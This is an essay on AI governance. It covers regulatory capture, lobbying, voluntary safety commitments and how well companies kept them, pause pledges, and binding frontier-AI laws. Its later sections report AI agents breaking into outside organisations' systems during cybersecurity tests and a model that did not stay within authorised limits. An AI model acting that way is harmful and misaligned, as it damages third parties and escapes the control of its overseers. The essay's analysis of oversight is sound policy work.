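*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. This definition excludes good rules that a company persuaded an agency to adopt and bad rules that officials came up with without industry's influence.

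In the classic theory, which goes back to the economist George Stigler in 1971, established companies seek strict rules that keep newcomers out. Later theories also cover companies that seek weak rules, selective enforcement or no rules at all.

To find out what was happening in American AI policy, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including four in Europe. The researchers contacted nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed interviewees a list of ways that industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant. The most common answers were:

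| Channel | What happens | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby policymakers directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers, who then influence policy | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts or select favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Policymakers defer to people with technical or social prestige | 7 |
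| Media capture | Companies influence journalists and their coverage | 7 |

Agenda-setting can be hard to distinguish from useful advice. One interviewee thought that announcements such as Anthropic's safety framework essentially set the agenda for regulation. All the laws and proposals that CSIS compared require a safety framework, which companies were already writing for themselves. If these frameworks work, lawmakers have sensibly borrowed the industry's expertise, but if they don't, companies have persuaded lawmakers to require something inadequate. Interviewees also described attempts to weaken the EU AI Act by raising its compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced.

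Companies' control of information makes such attempts harder to resist. Interviewees mentioned that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies select reassuring examples of responsible use. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know more than their opponents.

Staff move between government and AI companies. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, joined the French AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU AI Act. Companies have also funded technical staff in Congress. These staff may prevent badly designed laws, but one former staffer thought they also made the most extreme regulation somewhat less likely. Interviewees disagreed about how much the movement of staff mattered in 2024. Some expected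 it to increase once rules were in force, because companies would want to hire the people who had written them.

Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured. Most worried that capture would produce weak regulation or none, while only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. One economist said, much as Thomas did, that the argument about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" to training runs that cost a billion dollars. This is limited evidence against treating the "moat" as the main danger. The sample was small and not random, and the list of channels may have prompted some answers. The counts measure how often people mentioned a channel, not how much it changed policy.

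A newer study, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026) by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, has a larger count but a similar limitation. The researchers looked for 27 mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles and found 249 instances, but they say they did not measure the extent of capture. The most frequent justifications for these instances included appeals to the national interest and claims that regulation stifles innovation, which can be true even when they serve a company's interests. The study's categories also include disputed interpretations of copyright and privacy law, which may be objectionable without showing that anyone has captured a regulator.

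### What the money shows

AI companies' spending on lobbying has grown quickly. From July to September 2026, Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a quarterly record for each, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures add up to $5.79 million, but the watchdog group POGO put the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to different accounting methods. Anthropic spent at least $50,000 in the same quarter of 2023, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023), so its spending has grown about fortyfold from that minimum.

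Older technology companies still spend as much on lobbying as AI companies, or more. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* reports that Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter and that Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021. The subjects OpenAI listed included cybersecurity tests for frontier models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. But Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that listing a subject doesn't reveal which side the company took, and that spending doesn't prove it got what it wanted. AI companies failed at least once, when they tried to persuade Congress to ban state regulation of AI, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*.

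By 20 October 2026, groups favouring stronger safeguards had spent about $39 million on congressional races, compared with about $34 million by Leading the Future's network, according to CNBC figures cited in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. These figures contradict Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action and has claimed, according to Infobae, that all the money is on the side of no regulation. Much of the money for safeguards also came from industry. Scripps News reports that Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, one of the groups favouring stronger safeguards.

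The money has not reliably won elections either. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety legislation, while an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost his primary by 35% to 39%. In November, two committees on the industry's side spent $4.8 million on a Senate candidate who also lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Still, other politicians may see what happened to Bores and avoid the subject, which election results would not show.

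### Capture without a regulator

Opponents of state oversight see regulatory capture as a reason not to create a powerful regulator. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is especially likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who recognise how little they know ask the dominant companies for help, and those companies have their own interests. A captured licensing agency could be worse than none, because it could keep competitors out by law and reassure the public about models that nobody had properly checked.

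But self-regulation already gives companies much of what they would hope to gain by capturing a regulator. They write the requirements, control the information and decide whether they have complied. If capture mostly leads to weak rules or none, as most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared, then leaving oversight to industry to avoid capture means accepting a similar outcome in advance.

Private overseers are vulnerable to industry influence too. Wei and colleagues note that companies can influence auditors through money and professional contacts, and can send more people to standards committees than anyone else can. Supervised self-regulation adds a public agency, but companies could then try to influence both the industry body and its supervisor. Drawing on financial regulation, Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory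 Framework* that self-regulatory bodies can have a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

The risk of capture is therefore a reason to make any overseer harder to influence. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding, more technical expertise in government and civil society, outside review of rules, and stricter ethics requirements for officials who leave for industry. Most of their interviewees doubted that disclosure of lobbying would be enough. But an agency that bans its staff from later working for AI companies may find it even harder to recruit the experts it needs to understand those companies' models.

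## What have companies promised, and have they kept their promises?

In the United States, oversight of the most capable models has mostly consisted of companies making public promises and deciding for themselves how to keep them. Rost includes these voluntary commitments in his comparison of six arrangements because he considers them the mechanism that actually operates for frontier AI, though he thinks their design is the weakest of the six. Companies have been making such promises since July 2023, long enough to see how some turned out.

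A company that withdraws a promise before the time comes to keep it is more honest than one that breaks it, but the public ends up with about the same protection either way.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 President Biden's White House announced that seven companies had made eight commitments on AI safety: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple signed in July 2024. As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, summarise them, the companies promised to:

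- attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (known as red-teaming), with help from outside experts;
- share information about dangers with one another and with governments;
- protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers that training produces and that a thief could use to run the model;
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
- mark sound and images that their systems generate;
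- publish what their models can do, what they can't do and how they tested them;
- research the risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
- support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people understand AI.

The July version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version only to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The text didn't define how much red-teaming was enough, or what a company had to do to "empower" its trust and safety team. The White House created no way to monitor progress, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to tell the public anything. The commitments did outlast Biden's executive order on AI.

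### Seoul and the safety frameworks

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Signatories from outside the United States included Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China, which now calls itself Z.ai.

The companies' main promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds beyond which it considered a risk intolerable, and explain what it would do as a model approached them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The White House commitments had included tests, but no rules for what a company must do if a model failed them.

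A safety framework is a set of if-then rules. Suppose a developer decides that the danger begins when a model can guide someone with a basic biology degree through making a pathogen. The developer tests for that ability during training. If the model has it, the developer must delay release until certain protections are ready, such as filters on the model's answers and defences against theft of the weights.

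How well such a rule works depends on its threshold and on who applies it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could stop a release against the executives' wishes. The index's panel considered xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding because no procedure required a decision about release when a threshold was crossed.

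Some signatories did even less. When the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, Z.ai had published no framework and the panel was still urging Mistral to publish a full one. Both had agreed to the deadline in Seoul and were more than a year past it. This is probably the clearest breach on record, since anyone can check whether a company has published a document.

### The Accord of September 2026

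The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is only two pages long. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both of the earlier sets of commitments, are not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

1. Controls inside the company monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They concentrate on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and they should stop models from hacking outside systems.
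2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Business Standard points out that the Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. A company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree with that auditor on how to test the controls the company designed. The signatories themselves are to develop standards at regular meetings. The Accord contains no penalty for ignoring it and names no body to enforce it. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The Accord acknowledges that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense.

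The job of following it up went to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders include Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, and Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the Force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October and then had until 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI. At the meeting, it agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, but it didn't discuss any new laws or rules.

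The Force has taken an interest in how quickly companies report problems. Its first case concerned an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. Its leaders then warned developers that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated", and Michael began work on a system for reporting breaches and hacks to the government. The warning came with no new rules, so it rested on the government's existing powers, which are not negligible. In June, the administration had used export controls against Anthropic's models.

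On 3 December the Force's members met the six companies and set the first deadlines. CNA quoted the White House's account, in which some of the promises are firmer than others:

| Deadline | What each company is to do | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls | Agreed |
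| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place | Committed |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | "Will aim to" |

The companies have to hire auditors a month before they need any minimum standards for those auditors to apply, which is a little odd. The Accord has no record to judge yet, because all the deadlines were still ahead when the companies agreed to them. Even if every company meets every deadline, the public will know only that the auditors and committees exist, not how much the auditors saw or whether a committee ever changed a decision.

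### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce a promise?

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

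Suppose a developer advertises that it tests every model before release to see whether it can help with biological weapons, then skips the test to meet a launch date. The FTC could demand the company's records and bring a case, and it would have a good chance of showing that the claim was false. It might have more trouble showing that the claim mattered to customers, since few people choose a chatbot for its biosecurity testing. A hospital or bank buying the same model, however, might care a great deal.

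Most of the promises described above are harder to enforce. The FTC can't easily prove that a company failed to "empower" a team, or that it didn't "aim to" hold a meeting. A company can also openly change its policy before departing from it, and then it hasn't misled anyone about what it is doing now. Precise promises are more useful to the public but riskier for the company, so companies have an incentive to make vague ones.

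The usual remedy is also weak. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim under Section 5. It normally settles for a consent order, often lasting 20 years, in which the company agrees not to mislead people in the same way again and may have to accept outside assessments. If the company violates the order, the FTC can seek fines, which in 2025 were capped at a little over $50,000 per violation. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the FTC's quickest way to get money back for consumers. Refunds would in any case do little for the victim of an AI-assisted attack who had never bought anything from the developer.

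Facebook's case shows that this system is weak at first but can eventually impose a large penalty. In 2011, the company settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about their privacy, and paid no fine. In 2019, it paid $5 billion for violating the resulting order. A penalty that large would matter to any developer, but it came eight years after the first settlement, which is a very long time in frontier AI. In the earlier example of two competing firms, each would test its model properly only if it expected to lose more than 4 by skipping the tests. Under the FTC's usual approach, the expected fine for a first breach is zero, so the deterrent would have to come from bad publicity and legal costs.

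### Scoring the promises of 2023

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough check of the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored each of the 16 signatories on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores. A company scored 1 if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 if the researchers did not find enough evidence. They used documents available by 31 December 2024. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship model.

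Two researchers scored every item separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. That rate is respectable but not especially high, since two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, which means that it satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3%. The averages for each commitment varied even more:

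| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outside reports of flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper reports two average scores for the protection of model weights, 17% and 23%, because it scores Palantir inconsistently. Its text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored 0%, which produces the lower average, while its results table gives Palantir 100%, which produces the higher one. Either way, this was the weakest area, and most companies had published nothing that showed they were keeping the promise.

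The watermarking results look much better than they are because several companies got full marks for a commitment that didn't apply to them: they made no audio or image models, so they had nothing to watermark. Excluding this commitment lowers the overall average score from 53% to about 47%. By contrast, some signatories received zeros for protecting model weights, even though they largely don't develop models and had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring future commitments to each company or its place in the supply chain.

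Every indicator also counts equally. Public reporting has seven indicators and red-teaming has three, so a company could make up for poor red-teaming by publishing more about what its model is for. Red-teaming matters more for dangerous capabilities than the overall score suggests, and there was little evidence of it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had tested for all the kinds of risk listed in the commitment. They were also the only two with evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

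### Does silence mean a broken promise?

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may have protected its weights well but kept the details secret, which would be sensible if they could help a thief. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to prove what they had done. The 53% average therefore doesn't mean that companies broke 47% of their promises.

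Elsewhere, the study gave companies credit for a helpful step even when they did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores could therefore be too low where companies didn't disclose what they had done and too high where they publicised helpful steps.

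Public reporting avoids the main difficulty in judging whether companies kept their promises, because a company that promises to publish something and doesn't has broken its promise. Some companies have a defence, because the original promises were limited in scope. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also how they sell them. According to the paper's detailed results, only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations. This is fairly strong evidence that voluntary promises work best when keeping them also helps companies market their products.

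Companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the rest. Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes guidance on safety practices. But its members at the time were also among the largest AI companies, with the most staff to write reports and the most questions from journalists. The study can't separate these explanations. It also can't show whether the commitments changed any company's behaviour, because a developer that was going to red-team its models anyway gets the same score as one that started because it had promised the White House.

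Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did about each part of it. They point to Anthropic's public page that matches its actions to its promises, but they don't treat it as proof that Anthropic kept those promises. The Accord has deadlines, which the 2023 commitments lacked, but the White House's account of the December meeting included no requirement to publish the auditors' findings.

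### The AI Safety Index

The latest AI Safety Index, from July 2026, covers more recent conduct and grades how good companies' safety practices are, regardless of what they promised. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, using public material and a survey it sent them. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator.

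Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Three companies failed: xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The Future of Life Institute's summary gives these grades by area:

| Area | Best grade | Companies with an F, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | 4 |
| Current harms | B- | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | 2 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 6 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 4 |
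| Information sharing | B+ | 0 |

The companies did best at sharing information and worst at having a credible plan for existential safety, which means preparing for AI that could escape human control or cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Several of them say this is the danger they worry about most. Lack of effort doesn't fully explain the gap, because a company can become more transparent by publishing what it already knows, but nobody yet knows how to control a system much more capable than its makers.

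Small changes in these grades don't mean much. OpenAI and Anthropic both received a C+ in December 2025, according to an article on Magzter. By July OpenAI had fallen to a C, but eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives its score as 2.28, and a C+ begins at 2.3. According to the same article, the scores aren't a certification of how safely individual models perform.

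The institute isn't neutral either. It campaigns for slower AI development and organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* adds that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer the survey, which left the panel with less evidence about them. Mistral objected that the Index doesn't suit its approach of releasing models that users can download and modify. That may be a fair complaint about some of the indicators, but it hardly explains why Mistral still didn't have a full safety framework after promising one in Seoul.

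### The pledge to pause

Companies' most demanding promise was to stop development if they couldn't make a model safe. Anthropic had made this pledge the centre of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but dropped it in the policy's third version in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

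Anthropic had a serious reason. A company that stops alone may leave the field to less careful rivals, as employees of the leading companies said in their July statement. That risk was always going to make it hard to keep a promise to stop regardless of what rivals did.

But the new condition removes most of the pledge's value. A company with a large lead loses little by pausing. The danger that justified the pledge is greatest when several companies are close together and hurrying, and none of them has a significant lead then. If all the leading developers adopted Anthropic's condition, they could reach a dangerous threshold together without any of them having a duty to stop. A promise to pause if the others did too would be more useful, because each company would have something to gain by agreeing.

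The Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, with some companies making the pledge depend on what competitors did. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and recommended that Anthropic reverse its change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement. Between 2024 and 2026, all four companies also gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models.

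Anthropic announced the change to its framework, and companies had always been free to revise their own policies, so it would be unfair to say that Anthropic broke the framework. But in Seoul, all four companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the threshold, and that promise had no exception for a close race. The companies set the thresholds themselves, so they could probably argue that they still comply with the wording. It is difficult to see, though, how a pledge that depends on competitors fits the purpose of the Seoul promise.

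### The incidents of summer 2026

The Index's evidence stopped at the beginning of June, so its grades don't reflect that summer's incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, as described earlier. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI didn't work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

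Other companies then reported their own incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta reported a testing incident in August, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. In all of these incidents the models were being tested, not used by customers.

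Almost every promise from 2023 and 2024 concerned what a company would do before it released a model, so developers could keep those promises and still harm outsiders while testing. The Index's panel had noticed a related gap before the July break-ins, when it advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using models inside the company before using them widely, not afterwards. Only the Accord, which the companies signed after the break-ins, contains an explicit request that they stop their models from entering outside systems.

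The incidents are therefore weak evidence that companies break their promises, but stronger evidence that the promises left out something important. They also weaken the argument that developers can safely lead oversight because they know most about their models. OpenAI knew more than any government, but for several days it didn't know that its agents had attacked another company. Anthropic's earliest cases took more than three months to become public. A regulator would want to know whether the company was unaware of them for much of that time or knew and didn't disclose them.

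The disclosures also count in the companies' favour. Anthropic and Meta reported incidents that might otherwise have stayed secret, when doing so was bound to bring more scrutiny. OpenAI published a technical report and let METR investigate. But once one company's incident was public, the others had a reason to disclose theirs before somebody else did.

### Pauses and a shelved model

Companies have also paused some of their work. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted cybersecurity tests by outside evaluators and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering training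 and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

Most of these pauses came after something went wrong in public. They were short, and each company decided for itself when the problem was solved. Such a pause can delay a company by only weeks, whereas the old pledge to pause could have stopped it for as long as the danger lasted.

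Two decisions by OpenAI are better evidence of self-restraint, because neither simply followed a public embarrassment. On 7 August the company announced that it couldn't rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. It paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). A safety framework should lead a company to test a model, compare the result with a threshold and change what it does, as OpenAI did here. OpenAI released Astra in September but gave only a small group access to its full cyber abilities.

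OpenAI also shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The company had planned to release it in October, but in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within what people had authorised it to do. OpenAI held back a flagship product before any customer had used it, while its rivals were releasing new models. Anthropic had shown similar caution in April, when it gave its Mythos model only to a handful of trusted organisations.

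Later that autumn OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi's *AI #195* mentions among that week's new models. The delay did its job if OpenAI had fixed the fault, but achieved much less if OpenAI went ahead because competition had made waiting too expensive. Outsiders can tell which happened only if someone independent has seen the tests. That is partly why it matters that OpenAI has since agreed, according to Zvi's *AI #197*, to allow some form of evaluators inside the company.

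Government pressure makes the record harder to interpret. The Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published new or fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 while the US government was preparing the Accord. Companies might therefore have shown less restraint in 2026 without the prospect of being forced to.

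## What do binding laws require?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois require developers of frontier models to assess their models, write down how they will manage the dangers, and report serious incidents to the authorities. Outside China, a developer doesn't need official permission to release a frontier model. China reviews chatbots before they open to the public, but the review focuses on the content of their answers.

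| Law | Coverage | Duties before release | Deadline for reporting incidents | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Basic duties from 10<sup>23</sup> training operations; safety duties from 10<sup>25</sup>, or if the AI Office designates a smaller model | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it, and send the AI Office a report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office; outside evaluators, with exceptions |
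| California SB 53 | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Attorney general; outside evaluation is optional |
| New York RAISE Act | The same thresholds as California | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A new state office and the attorney general; outside evaluation is optional |
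| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of large-scale models, and their auditors | Publish a safety framework and assess the model's risks | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 |
| China's generative AI rules | Services for the Chinese public that could influence opinion | Pass a security assessment and file with the regulator | Prompt report of illegal content | The provider or a tester it hires, then the regulator |

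The European threshold covers far more models than the American ones. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI from May 2026, CSIS counted about fifteen models between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but only three above 10<sup>26</sup>: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The true number above the American threshold is probably higher, because companies rarely publish their training compute and California also counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic has published a framework to comply with SB 53, although none of its models is among the three.

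The American laws also cover a narrower set of harms. They define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In the EU, a serious incident can be a single death, a serious cybersecurity breach, a violation of fundamental rights or damage to the environment.

July's attack on Hugging Face shows why the definition of a reportable incident matters. The EU Code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so its deadline would have been 25 July if the rules apply to a model in testing. California's SB 53 treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is hurt, though it has a separate category for models that deceive their developer. OpenAI therefore might not have had to report the break-in to the state. California does require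 large developers to send its emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which the voluntary commitments of 2023 did not.

Penalties differ even more than thresholds. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns in about 26 minutes. New York's legislature first approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the final law lowered these to $1 million and $3 million. Fines this small can deter a large developer only if the state counts many separate violations or the bad publicity hurts more than the fine.

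### What China reviews

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in China, so a company that only develops a model, or uses it internally, is exempt. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

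A technical standard from February 2024 specified what the assessment should contain. The provider needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. The risks included challenges to "core socialist values", discrimination, breaches of business ethics and violations of other people's rights, but the standard barely covered weapons or loss of human control.

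The regulator had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024. This is good evidence that a state can review AI products before release without halting the industry, but weaker evidence that it could review them for catastrophic risks. An official can judge a chatbot's answers by reading them, but testing whether it could help someone misuse a pathogen takes specialists and much more time. The World Internet Conference recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, which the filing rules don't yet require.

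The Interim Measures set no fines of their own. The regulator can suspend a service or impose penalties under China's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

### How the EU wrote its Code

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. Because the technology was so new, lawmakers left most of the details of how to do this to a Code of Practice, which the companies would help to write.

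Work on the Code began in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. The chairs published three drafts, took comments on each, and held separate workshops with the companies that would have to follow the rules. They finished on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

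The fiercest argument about safety was over whether to require outside evaluators. The Act allows developers to evaluate their own models, and CSIS reports that the industry thought requiring outsiders went beyond the Act. Bengio and other researchers replied that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". The final Code requires outside evaluators unless the new model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the developer can't find suitable experts.

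The first exception could cover a great many models, because developers often release models as a series of small updates, each similar to the one before. The developer first judges whether two models are similar enough, so the requirement's effect depends heavily on whether the AI Office challenges that judgment.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that the separate workshops gave developers privileged access to the people writing the Code. Other campaigners objected when a draft changed the assessment of risks to fundamental rights from mandatory to optional. The final Code always requires analysis of four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Copyright holders thought the Code protected their work too weakly. Meta refused to sign, saying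 the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

A company has to obey the Act whether or not it signs the Code, which is a voluntary way of proving compliance, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. A signatory can point to the Code's measures, while other companies have to show that their own methods are adequate. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and that other companies can expect more requests for information. It must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

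Signing therefore gives a company some predictability in return for more detailed obligations. Those obligations are also harder to ignore than the 2023 White House commitments, because a regulator can now demand the evidence.

### Why did the strict American bills fail?

CSIS found that the most demanding state bills on frontier AI failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing company practice became law. The main example of a failed bill, California's SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and at least $100 million of computing to train. It would have placed duties on developers, operators of the computing clusters they use, and auditors. Developers would have needed the ability to completely shut down a model and modified copies of it. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome.

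Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, after strong opposition from industry. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. That is a reasonable criticism of compute thresholds, but it applies equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. Legislators considered letting the attorney general propose including smaller developers, then dropped the idea. SB 53's lighter duties are a much better explanation for the different outcome than Newsom's stated objection.

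Two other bills lost their mandatory outside checks before becoming law. California's legislators added them to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed them before the final vote. The first version of New York's RAISE Act also required them, but they met fierce opposition and were not in the text the governor signed. Both laws instead require developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. New York also removed the bill's whistleblower protections and its rule against releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

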